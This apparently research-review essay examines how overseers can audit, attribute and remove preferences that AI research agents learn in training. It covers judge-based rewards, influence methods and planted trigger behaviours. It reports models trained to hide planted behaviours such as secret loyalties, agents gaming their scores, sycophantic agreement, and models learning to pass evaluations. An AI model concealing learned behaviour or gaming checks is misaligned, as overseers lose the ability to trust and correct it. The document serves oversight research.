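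Falck and colleagues introduced the credit weights to keep training stable. When they restarted from a late stage of training with uniform credit, the average reward collapsed after 50 steps. In 577,585 turns they analysed, the judge gave most credit to the early and middle parts of a rollout and to turns that delegated work to Codex. This is plausible, since those turns contain many of the important decisions, but they did not test whether the turns with the most credit caused the good results.

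Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. The science tasks are the better test because Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks. Its average score on the science tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, based on its own rollouts and the judge's feedback, barely narrowed the gap.

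The same kind of judge supplied both the rewards and these scores, so it matters whether people agree with it. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank rollouts on ten tasks where their judge disagreed with a simpler one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.19 between the judge and the experts, 0.30 between two experts, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, since these were chosen to be contentious. In another study, experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the study included only tasks where the judge already put Faraday far ahead. Training may therefore have taught Faraday the judge's preferences more than the experts'.

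### What a person could inspect afterwards

Faraday's individual runs are unusually easy to read. The software keeps the agent's conversation as a single history and never condenses it. The agent has to save its code and figure to a version-controlled repository as it goes, keep a write-up, and leave the log folder alone. Because Inherent runs the model itself, its staff can also read the model's reasoning, which companies that sell access to closed models may hide.

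One of these runs involved a 2002 paper on teaching a neural network to produce precisely timed signals. Training failed at first, and Codex tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and worked out a training method that succeeded. An overseer can find this decision in the transcript and see that it was a good one.

Why Faraday tends to make such decisions is harder to establish. Its instructions forbid fabricated results, and it learned from human scientific writing before Inherent trained it, so the tendency may not come from Inherent's training. The untrained Qwen model had the same instructions and tools and was the weakest agent in the comparison, so reinforcement learning accounts for Faraday's overall gain. But the comparison doesn't show whether Faraday's habit of insisting on real training is new or, if it is, which runs produced it.

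| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | What the agent tried, in what order, and with what result | How much each run changed the model |
| Rewards | Which attempts training favoured | What made them better |
| Grader comments and credit weights | What the judge praised, and which turns it thought mattered | Whether those turns caused the result |
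| Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | How the model's choices differed before and after a stretch of training | Which runs in that stretch made the difference |

An auditor has these records only if the developer saved them. Even complete records don't show which runs led to which preferences, because training doesn't record this. Each of Faraday's 659 training steps combined up to 80 rollouts, eight for each of ten tasks. The optimiser (the procedure that applies the updates) also carries over a running average from earlier steps. The credit weights are the closest thing to a recorded reason, but they are a judge's opinion of one run, and training uses them only as multipliers. Training data attribution can estimate afterwards which runs led to a preference.

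Comparing checkpoints is a direct but coarse test. If one training step raised the share of plans that start with filtering from 70% to 71%, an auditor would need about 33,000 plans from each checkpoint to detect the change reliably (80% power at the 5% significance level). Over a few hundred steps, the shift could become large enough to see with 50 plans, but any of tens of thousands of rollouts might have caused it.

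With no record of what the model learned, researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Falck and colleagues conclude that Faraday "has learned to value insights intrinsically" because its best score so far climbed in steps during a run, although it never saw the judge's scores. But they looked at only the strongest of eight rollouts for each of nine tasks, and a best-so-far score can't go down. An agent that kept refining its figure until time ran out could produce the same curves.

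### Why nobody can delete a single experience

A lesson in a file is stored in one place, so a person can delete it and leave a marker, called a tombstone, that records the deletion. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues write that "parametric memory", which is stored in the weights, "has no tombstone". Han and colleagues rate memory in the weights as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion.

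Part of the difficulty is that the preference has no location of its own. The parameters that make an agent favour filtering also help it to write code and English, so changing them can damage other abilities. The rest of the difficulty comes from the order of training. The final weights are the starting weights plus every update:

θ_T = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

Subtracting a saved Δ₁₀₀ from the final weights does not fully undo step 100, because the training procedure computed each later update from weights that already included Δ₁₀₀, using rollouts that the altered model had written. If step 100 made the agent try filtering more often, later steps trained on more filtering runs and strengthened the preference further, and the subtraction does not remove those later changes.

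To undo the step properly, the developer would have to return to the checkpoint before it and repeat all the training after it. For Faraday this means 560 steps and up to 44,800 rollouts, or as much as 33,000 hours of agent time under its time limits. The repeated run would also produce a somewhat different model, because the rollouts are random. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues found no work on memory in the weights with a way to trace a behaviour to one update and reverse that update without replaying the training. Rollback is rare for every kind of agent memory, and only 27 of the works they surveyed offer any form of it.

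Deletion would have been useful in Faraday's training. Inherent corrected the captions in 17% of the tasks for the last 24 steps, after 635 steps with the uncorrected ones. If any of the uncorrected captions had taught the agent a bad habit, the final steps may have weakened it, but nobody can remove only what the model learned from the uncorrected captions. If the agent had written lessons with links to their source tasks, a person could have found and checked each one from the affected tasks.

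Removable adapters limit the damage, but a person can delete only whole adapters. With separate adapters for each category, as in PEAM, a developer could discard everything the agent had learned about selecting data but could not remove a single mistaken conclusion about filtering. Inherent also trained Faraday through adapters. If it kept them separate from the base model, removing them would restore Qwen3.6-27B and undo all 659 training steps.

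A developer could instead train the model against the unwanted preference, for example by giving low rewards to plans that start with filtering. The agent would then propose filtering less often, perhaps even where it is the right choice. The new training adds another update but leaves the original experience in the weights.

Deletion can also fail when an agent has both a lesson library and trained weights. If a developer has distilled the filtering card into the model and an overseer later deletes the card, the agent may still start with filtering. An auditor who trusts the library will no longer find the lesson there and will look for another explanation for the behaviour. Han and colleagues recommend keeping outside records of where memory in the weights came from, logging each edit, and testing whether an update changed only the behaviour it was meant to change. If a record listed the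 filtering card among the sources of a training run, the overseer would at least know that deleting the file was not enough.

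## Can training data attribution find the experiments behind a preference?

Training data attribution methods are meant to identify which runs produced a preference, usually by comparing how each training example changes the weights with how a behaviour depends on those weights.

### Would the preference be there without this run?

Attribution starts from a counterfactual question, which in the 40-trial example is whether the model would still try filtering first if the developer had left run 7 out of its training. The direct test, called leave-out retraining, is to train the model again without that run and compare the two models. Repeating this for every run would take far too long, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the answer from the trained model, without retraining.

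Their method imagines giving one training example *z* slightly more weight in the training loss, and asks how fast some quantity *f* would change as a result:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained weights and *L(z, θ̂)* is the loss, or error, on example *z*. The gradient ∇*L* lists, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and ∇*f* is the same list for *f*. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all *n* training examples. It describes how strongly the training data constrain the weights. Removing *z* is the same as changing its weight in the average loss by −1/*n*, so the predicted change in *f* is −I/*n*. Koh and Liang mostly take *f* to be the loss on a test example, but it can also be a measure of preference.

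A model with two weights is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it predicts how many points an experiment will gain, where w₁ is the expected gain from filtering the data and w₂ is the expected gain from halving the learning rate. It trains on three runs, and its loss on each is half the squared error. The best fit is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The overseer wants to know which runs made w₁ so large, so *f* is w₁ and ∇*f* is (1, 0).

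For these runs, *H* has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The model predicts a gain of 3 for run A, which gained 4, so the gradient of the loss on A is (−1, −1). Multiplying this by the inverse gives (−1, −1), and reversing the sign gives an influence of +1 on w₁. With three runs, the formula predicts that removing A would change w₁ by −1/3.

| Run | What the agent did | Gain | Predicted change in w₁ without it | Actual change after refitting | TracIn score |
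|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Filtered and halved the learning rate | 4 | −0.33 | −1 | +1.50 |
| B | Filtered only | 1 | +0.67 | +2 | −0.56 |
| C | Halved the learning rate only | 0 | −0.33 | −1 | 0 |

The formula predicts the direction of every change correctly but gets the sizes wrong by a factor of three, because it assumes a tiny change and removing one run out of three is a large one. With ten copies of each run it is much more accurate, predicting a change of −0.033 for removing one copy of A when the true change is −0.036. But removing all ten copies of A still lowers w₁ by 1, almost three times the sum of the ten separate effects. A research agent that tries small variations on one idea produces many nearly identical runs, and each may seem to matter little even if together they created the preference.

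Removing run C from the training data halves the gain the model expects from filtering, even though C didn't involve filtering. In C, halving the learning rate alone gained nothing, so the model attributes more of A's success to the filter. An overseer who searched the logs for filtering trials would miss C.

The formula assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Koh and Liang retrained a simple digit classifier, leaving out individual examples, and the results closely matched the formula's predictions. They also report useful estimates for some models that don't meet the assumptions. Language models are far from meeting them. The Hessian is also very large, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. Koh and Liang compute only its products with particular vectors instead of writing it out, but this still takes a lot of compute.

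### Following the path of training

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, do without the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much the loss on a test example *z′* fell each time training used the example *z*. Replaying every step would be impractical, so they use saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

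The sum runs over the checkpoints. At checkpoint *i*, the weights are *wᵢ* and the learning rate (the size of a training step) is *ηᵢ*. The loss is ℓ, and the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. A positive product means that a training step on *z* would also reduce the loss on *z′*. To score a preference, an auditor can replace the loss on *z′* with −w₁, so that a positive score means the run raised w₁.

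Suppose the small model starts with both weights at zero and makes two passes over A, B and C, in that order, with a learning rate of 0.5. The developer saves a checkpoint after each pass, at (1.5, 1) and (1.625, 0.875). At both checkpoints the model's prediction for run A is 1.5 too low, so each checkpoint adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to A's score, for a total of 1.5.

In the actual training steps, A raised w₁ by 2.75. The checkpoints miss A's largest step, which came at the start. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), scoring only at selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. Run C gets a score of zero because its own steps never move w₁. But if the developer repeats the two passes without C, w₁ ends at 1.375 instead of 1.625. By lowering w₂ in the first pass, C left more of A's gain unexplained, so the second step on A raised w₁ further, an indirect effect of the kind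 TracIn leaves out.

TracIn needs only a run's gradient, so it can also score a run that was never in the training data. A high score means that the run would push the model towards filtering, but the developer has to confirm from records that the model trained on it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation (2022)* also calls the assumptions behind TracIn's ideal version unrealistic, because developers don't train on one example at a time with plain gradient descent.

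Still, the method works well for some purposes, such as finding mislabeled images. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the top fifth for influence functions and for another method contained less than half.

*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method of the same name for larger models. TRAK treats the trained model as linear near its final weights. It uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then adjusts for directions that many examples share, which partly replaces the inverse Hessian, and averages over several projections and checkpoints. The accuracy of TRAK's scores depends on how good the linear approximation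 is.

### When the model writes its own training data

All three methods treat the training data as fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so leaving out one run changes which runs come later. An early filtering success therefore contributes to the preference partly through later experiments that the agent would not otherwise have run.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, warn that if attribution ignores this loop, its errors may compound exponentially from round to round. The loop's effect is also hard to calculate, because the choice of the next experiment is a random draw, which has no gradient. They avoid the problem by analyzing one round at a time, since within a round the model trains on a fixed buffer of recent experience and TracIn can score each record in it.

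They trace, among other quantities, the log-probability of taking a given action in a given situation, which is close to what an overseer wants to know about a preference. In a driving simulation, they traced how an agent learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records paired slowing down with a good outcome, or another action with a bad one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one being traced, and near the end the influence scores were mostly noise. If research agents learn in the same way, a preference for filtering could come largely from early runs on quite different data.

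Hu and colleagues showed that dropping the records that scored as harmful reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67% across their simulated tasks. They acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a high score doesn't establish that the model would lack the preference without the record.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies the same idea to language models learning to reason. Its method, I-PPO, scores each of the 512 rollouts in a buffer by whether its gradient points the same way as the gradient from worked solutions that people prefer. It drops the rollouts with negative scores before training, which adds 0.12 seconds per rollout. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO significantly outperformed three other training methods in 36 of 45 settings. Among rollouts that reached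 the right answer, those with negative scores more often contained flawed or nonsensical reasoning.

An overseer could use the I-PPO scores to see which rollouts the developer discarded and why. The scores don't explain later behaviour, because they compare each rollout with a set of good solutions at the moment of training. A filtering trial with sound reasoning would get a positive score even if the agent later filtered far too often.

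Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend attribution across rounds. They define the influence of one use of a training sample *z\** as

RL-LOO(z*; f) = f(θ̃) − f(θ)

where θ is the final weights and θ̃ is the weights that training would have reached had it skipped *z\** once and then continued, including the different experience that the altered model would have collected. This is the overseer's question, asked of a model that writes its own data. To estimate the answer without retraining, they follow the small shift Δ in the weights that skipping the sample causes:

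Δₜ,ⱼ = Aₜ,ⱼ Δₜ,ⱼ₋₁ + Bₜ,ⱼ Δₜ,₀

Here *t* counts later rounds and *j* counts updates within a round. The matrix *A* describes how the shift propagates through later updates on the same data, much as run C affected w₁ through the second step on run A. The matrix *B* accounts for the shifted weights causing the model to collect different data at the start of each round.

A sample's estimated effect can change from harmful to beneficial when it is measured over more rounds. In a game where the agent lands a spacecraft, this happened with two samples that helped to steady the craft, which looked harmful over one round and beneficial over several. Liu and colleagues then tested the estimates on two simulated walking robots. They removed sets of samples, retrained, and measured how well the estimates ranked the resulting changes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. RL-IF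 scored 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

RL-IF does better than TracIn but still only weakly predicts the effect of removing data, and it was tested over only two consecutive rounds. Leaving out the *B* term made almost no difference in that test, which suggests that feedback through later data might matter less than Hu and colleagues feared. Liu and colleagues leave open when it becomes important. It could matter more for research agents, since an early decision about which direction to pursue can determine hundreds of later experiments, whereas a walking robot keeps encountering similar terrain.

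### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Testing whether attribution works on language models trained this way requires a behaviour whose true cause is known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted such a behaviour. The preprint, by a single independent researcher, tests one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using software called BehaviorTrace, but it runs controls that most work on attribution omits.

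The planted behaviour was writing "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the nonsense word "frobnitz". Nautiyal first trained the model on ten examples of the pairing, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus reward if they contained QZXBT. The rollouts that received the bonus are the true cause of the behaviour. To measure the behaviour, Nautiyal counted how many responses to 20 new prompts containing the trigger included QZXBT. He repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

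Leave-out retraining confirmed the cause. Without the bonus rollouts, the share of prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds (seven, three and six prompts out of 20). Leaving out the same number of other rollouts at random changed nothing on any seed. These results come from an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, in which the bonus applied throughout training. They also predate Nautiyal's checks that each run had started afresh and finished, which later caught one invalid run. The contrast with random removal is clear, but the sizes of the drops are rough.

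Nautiyal then tested whether gradient methods could find the cause without retraining.

| Measure | Chance | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus, ranking by similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| The same, ranking by gradient size alone | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Telling rollouts with the behaviour from those without, by gradient direction | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
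| The same, by gradient size alone | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of the trigger word's own gradient to the behaviour | 0 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The result in the first row is more than four times chance, and versions of TracIn and TRAK did about as well. But ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, gave nearly the same result and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

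This is because, in GRPO, a group has no effect on the weights when all four of its rollouts earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with bonuses tended to have larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something. Among early steps that had any effect on the weights, no method did noticeably better than a random ranking. This part of the experiment gave every rollout in a step the same combined gradient, so it could not have distinguished between rollouts in the same step.

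Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout at step 100. The training logs held only hashes (short fingerprints of the text), so he generated new rollouts from the saved checkpoint. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, and responses without it had low probability under the model. Ranking responses by that probability did at least as well as any gradient method.

After he corrected for this, the results varied by seed. Gradient size separated the rollouts on seed 0, direction did on seed 1, and both did on seed 2. On seed 1, a fresh set of rollouts from the same checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, indistinguishable from chance. An auditor with one seed and one set of rollouts could have reached either conclusion and had a confidence interval to support it.

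The last row is more encouraging. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger word QZXBT with the gradient of producing it where it occurred in the model's responses, and the two aligned on all three seeds. When he put the word at the start of an artificial reply, the alignment disappeared, and on one seed it reversed. A whole response contains many tokens unrelated to the behaviour, and their gradients outweigh those of the few relevant ones. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, although a single made-up word is about the easiest passage to score.

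### A preference without a trigger word

A preference for filtering has no equivalent of QZXBT. The agent can express it as "clean the corpus", "drop low-quality documents" or a line of code with a threshold, and it also shows in what the agent leaves out. An auditor could score the passage in each rollout where the agent chose its first experiment, but the same choice will look different in every project. A log search would also have found nearly all of Nautiyal's bonus rollouts, but a search for filtering would return thousands of mostly irrelevant runs and miss runs like C.

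The cause of a research preference is also likely to be spread out, perhaps over thousands of runs that each contributed a little. Nautiyal, by contrast, deliberately concentrated the bonus in early training to make sure there was something to find.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a behaviour of this kind in an ordinary training pipeline. In this behaviour, a model answers a factual question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, did this 12% of the time before one stage of training and 32% after it. That stage used about 260,000 pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer one response in each pair.

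None of the pairs showed the behaviour. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both responses did what the user asked. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by comparing the change in the model's internal activity with the difference between the pair's two responses. Filtering out the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had reduced another behaviour by 63%, but here filtering out 60,000 barely changed the behaviour. They estimate that a developer could discard more than 70% of the data and still get the same behaviour.

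They did find a cause by retraining on data from different sources. In half of the pairs, a large model had written all the preferred responses and a small model all the rejected ones, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When the labels were reversed, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

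Leaving out one pair at a time would therefore have shown no effect from any pair, although the data as a whole caused the behaviour. Overseers of a research agent may do better to test the effect of whole sources of runs, such as one project, one dataset or one grader. For instance, if the model that grades rollouts gives slightly higher scores to tidy-looking data, it could slightly reinforce filtering across thousands of runs on unrelated problems. No single run would look suspicious, but replacing the grader and retraining would reveal the grader's effect.

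Blank and colleagues studied training on pairs of responses, not reinforcement learning on an agent's own experiments. GRPO also learns from differences between attempts, so a preference could plausibly spread through its data in the same way, but nobody has shown that it does. The comparison with Nautiyal's results suggests that an overseer should find out whether a few runs or many caused a preference before trusting a list of the ten most influential. An easy check is to leave out the runs with the highest attribution scores, then leave out the same number chosen at random, and compare the results.

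### What an overseer of the 40-trial agent could claim

Suppose the developer trained the model on the 40 trials along with thousands of other rollouts, and the model now starts most projects by filtering. The developer kept the full text of the rollouts and a checkpoint from just before the model was trained on the 40 trials.

| Claim | What it would take | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "These trials pushed the model towards filtering when it trained on them." | Repeat only the updates that used the trials, with and without them, and compare the probability of a plan that starts with filtering | Affordable |
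| "These trials rank among the most influential on this preference." | Attribution scores that beat gradient size and random rankings, over several seeds and sets of rollouts | Not reliable with current methods |
| "Without these trials, the model would start with filtering less often." | Repeat all later training, several times, with and without them | Possible but expensive |
| "The model starts with filtering because it helped in 12 of 20 trials." | A record of the reason | Not available from the weights |

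Testing the first claim requires no new experiments by the agent, since the developer already has the rollouts for those updates. Hu and colleagues used a similar single-round rerun to check that removing harmful records improved learning. Such a rerun covers only a few steps, and later training may have reinforced or reversed the effect of those updates.

The third claim matters most to an overseer, but even a perfect test might show that most of the preference remains after the 40 trials are removed, because models lean towards filtering anyway. In Nautiyal's experiment, the ten warm-up examples created a similar leaning. On seed 0, the model still produced QZXBT on about 65% of prompts after he removed the bonus rollouts.

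Leaving the trials out also doesn't stop the agent from generating similar ones. If the retrained model runs its own filtering trials 50 steps later and they succeed, it may end up with the same preference. The test would then correctly show that the preference didn't depend on these 40 trials, but the overseer might wrongly conclude that experience with filtering had nothing to do with it. To test whether that experience mattered, the developer would have to remove filtering trials throughout the rerun or give them neutral rewards, which would change much more of the training.

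Retraining a model the size of Nautiyal's takes little compute. One of his training runs used 1,000 steps of 16 rollouts, or 16,000 short responses. A fair test needs at least three versions of the training data (all the data, the suspect runs removed, and an equal number of random runs removed) with three seeds each, which makes nine training runs and 144,000 responses.

Research rollouts cost far more. Repeating Faraday's training from step 100 nine times, at up to 33,000 hours of agent time each, could take nearly 300,000 hours. At one-seventh of a GPU per rollout, that comes to about 42,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments would cost around $85,000, not including the cost of running the agent, the coding tool it delegates to and the judge. A large laboratory could afford this for one important question, but not for every choice that an overseer wants to understand.

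Nine runs may also be too few. The strength of Nautiyal's planted behaviour was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on the three seeds under identical settings, a standard deviation of 0.3. If a research preference varied as much, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two versions would take about 140 runs of each (80% power at the 5% significance level). A preference measured as a share of thousands of plans might vary less, and using the same seeds for both versions might cancel some of the noise, but nobody has tested either for research agents. By comparison, testing whether a written card affects the agent's plans took 250 plans and no retraining.

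Developers can make attribution easier by preparing for it during training. If they save a checkpoint before adding each new source of runs and keep those runs together, an overseer can test the source as a group and repeat only the training that came after it. They also need to keep the text of every rollout. Nautiyal's logs kept only hashes, so he could not examine the rollouts that had taught the model its behaviour, even though the cause was planted and the answer known.

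## Can a learned preference be read from the model itself?

If attribution to training runs is too weak or takes too much compute, an overseer can examine the trained model instead. The overseer can record which experiments it chooses, ask it about its preferences, or look at its internal activity. An outside auditor who never sees the training data may have no other options.

### Offering the agent matched choices

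The most direct way to measure a preference is to offer the agent two research proposals and record which one it picks. For the agent trained on the 40 trials, the overseer writes pairs in which one proposal filters the training data and the other changes the architecture. The proposals match in length, expected gain and cost, so they differ only in research direction. Half the pairs concern uncleaned web text and half encyclopedia articles. Each pair appears in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. In some extra pairs, filtering costs two, four or eight times as much as the architecture change.

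The overseer then fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

u = β_F · filter − β_C · log₂(cost)

Here *u* is the appeal of a proposal, and *filter* is 1 for a filtering proposal and 0 for an architecture change. β_F is how strongly the agent prefers filtering, and β_C is how much each doubling of the cost lowers that appeal. At equal cost, β_F is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing filtering, so an agent that picks filtering 70% of the time has a β_F of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Dividing β_F by β_C gives the number of times the cost of filtering must double, relative to the architecture change, before the agent is indifferent between them.

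The table gives invented results for three checkpoints. In all three, β_C is 0.5, and β_F is the average for the two kinds of text.

| Checkpoint | Chose filtering, web text | Chose filtering, encyclopedia text | β_F | Agent is indifferent when filtering costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 40 trials | 140 of 200 | 136 of 200 | 0.80 | 3.0 times as much |
| Just after them | 164 | 160 | 1.45 | 7.5 times |
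| 300 steps later | 148 | 146 | 1.02 | 4.1 times |

The 40 trials supported filtering only on web text, but in the table, the agent's preference for filtering rises by about the same amount on both kinds of text. The agent has learned to prefer filtering without learning the limits on that conclusion, which an insight card would have included. The overseer can find this out without seeing any training runs.

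By the last checkpoint, the preference is no longer clearly stronger than it was at the start. An auditor who tested only the final model would have missed the shift, even though the agent might have chosen dozens of experiments while the preference was stronger.

Each choice is a short answer, so these tests take far less compute than collecting full research plans. A developer who can see the model's output probabilities may not need repeated samples, because one pass through the model gives the probability of each option. If the agent reasons at length before choosing, the developer does need repeated samples, because the reasoning varies between attempts.

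The test covers only the preferences that the overseer thought to write pairs for. The 40-trial agent also dropped the idea of changing the order of the training examples, and no pair about filtering would reveal that. An agent may also choose differently during a project than it does when shown the pairs, as did the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' test that cut its planned exploration short. The overseer can check for this by giving the agent the same pairs in the middle of a project, when the budget is real and the agent will have to run whatever it picks.

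### Testing an agent that keeps learning

Preferences can change whenever the agent learns, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, therefore argue that evaluators should study how a system's behaviour develops with experience, not just the version its developer releases. Their argument covers systems that learn within a session, write to an external store or change their weights after release, so it applies both to an agent with a lesson library and to one trained on its own rollouts.

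They propose running the system for a long time in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated tasks and users. The evaluators periodically pause learning and measure what the system can do and what it tends to do. The table above is a small example of this. The evaluators then use the measurements to train a monitor that forecasts later behaviour from the system's current state and the experience it is about to have. For a research agent, the monitor might predict β_F after the next 100 runs and alert the overseer if the forecast is extreme or very uncertain.

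Pacchiardi and colleagues borrow two obstacles from the study of dynamical systems. Tiny differences in early experience can grow until the outcome is unpredictable (chaotic sensitivity), and a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, with early experience determining which one it settles into. Suppose many copies of an agent each try filtering once and an architecture change once, then stick with whichever helped. At the success rates in the 40 trials (60% for filtering and 20% for architecture changes), about 8% of the copies would see only the architecture change succeed, since 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Those copies would then collect mostly architecture results. An overseer who had tested only one copy would probably not know that others had developed differently.

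One example is enough to show that a system has such a problem, but showing that it doesn't is much harder. In their position paper, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers make learning easier to evaluate, for instance with update rules that shrink small differences and circuit breakers that pause learning or roll it back. They say that only experiments can show how serious the obstacles are in a given system.

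Testing can also change the agent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that if a model keeps learning while evaluators test it, the tests become part of its training, and it may learn to pass them. The overseer of a research agent can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the answers out of later training data. The post also suggests "drift bounds", limits on how far a model may move from its evaluated state before someone has to evaluate it again. A limit on β_F would be easy to state, but someone would still have to decide how much change is too much.

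### Asking the agent for its reasons

Asking the agent why it chose filtering takes less work than any test, but its answer may not be the real reason. Suppose the agent says it picked filtering because it cost less. The overseer can check this against the fitted preferences. Just after the 40 trials, the agent would pick filtering 88% of the time if it cost half as much as the architecture change, and 72% of the time if it cost twice as much. Cost affects the choice, but the agent would usually pick filtering even if it cost more.

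Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can test whether this text affects the choice by editing it and letting the model continue from the edited version. For example, the overseer could change "this web text is full of spam" to "someone has already cleaned this text". If the model then switches to an architecture change, the sentence affected its choice. This test doesn't show why the model wrote about spam in the first place, which may still be because of the preference in its weights.

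An agent trained on the 40 trials might describe its own tendency correctly ("I usually start with the data"), but it can't look up the 12 successes that produced it.

A developer can also train a model to hide what it has learned. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. Agents are not usually trained to conceal their research preferences. The agents at Arcadia Impact admitted to gaming their score when asked, though it is easier to report recent actions in the same conversation than to explain what training did to the weights.

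### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to teach models to give that kind of account. They started with an ordinary model *M* and made thousands of slightly different versions, each fine-tuned to have a known new behaviour. Then they trained a single adapter that, when attached to any of these versions, makes it say what had changed. The training minimises

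L(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ L_SFT(Mᵢ ⊕ A, qᵢ, yᵢ)

Here *Mᵢ* is a fine-tuned model, ⊕ means attaching the adapter *A*, *qᵢ* is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and *yᵢ* is the true answer. The researchers knew the true answers because they had planted each change themselves. The loss *L_SFT* is low when the model with the adapter gives the true answer a high probability.

In the main experiment, each version brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others with different topics. Another model scored the answers on a five-point scale. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter. Without it, they averaged 1.21 when the researchers asked the question directly and 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from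 the answers to 20 ordinary questions. The average with the adapter was nearly as high, 4.66, when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character that was not in the adapter's training data.

The method failed when Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the code instead of the topic. On each of five models, it got none of the 100 test cases right. They suspect that working out what triggers a behaviour is harder than producing the behaviour, but they call this partly speculation. For research judgment, this failure could matter more than the success. In a preference such as "favours filtering on uncleaned web text", "favours filtering" corresponds to the topic, and the scope, "on uncleaned web text", corresponds to the code. A meaningful scope might be easier to recover than a random three-digit number, which is about as hard to recover as a condition can be, but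 the experiment gives no evidence either way.

The adapter also didn't transfer between kinds of change. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news stories that the model had learned, and it scored 4.22. When they used each adapter on the other's kind of change, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, close to those from simply asking the model. To use this method on research preferences, a developer would need thousands of model versions trained to have known research preferences. Each version in the experiments had only one planted change, whereas training on thousands of rollouts changes many things at once.

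Even so, such a description could save the overseer a lot of guessing. If the adapter outputs that the model now favours short experiments, the overseer can write matched pairs of short and long experiments to check this.

### Comparing two versions from the inside

The overseer can also compare the model's internal activity before and after training, which researchers call model diffing. One technique, the crosscoder, breaks the activity of both versions into a shared set of features. The overseer then looks for features that appear in only one version or are much stronger in one than in the other.

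Goel and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted a model's existing abilities and seldom created new ones. This makes a learned preference for filtering hard to find, because the model already had some representation of data quality and often suggested filtering before training. After training, the auditor would see familiar features used a little more, along with thousands of other small changes.

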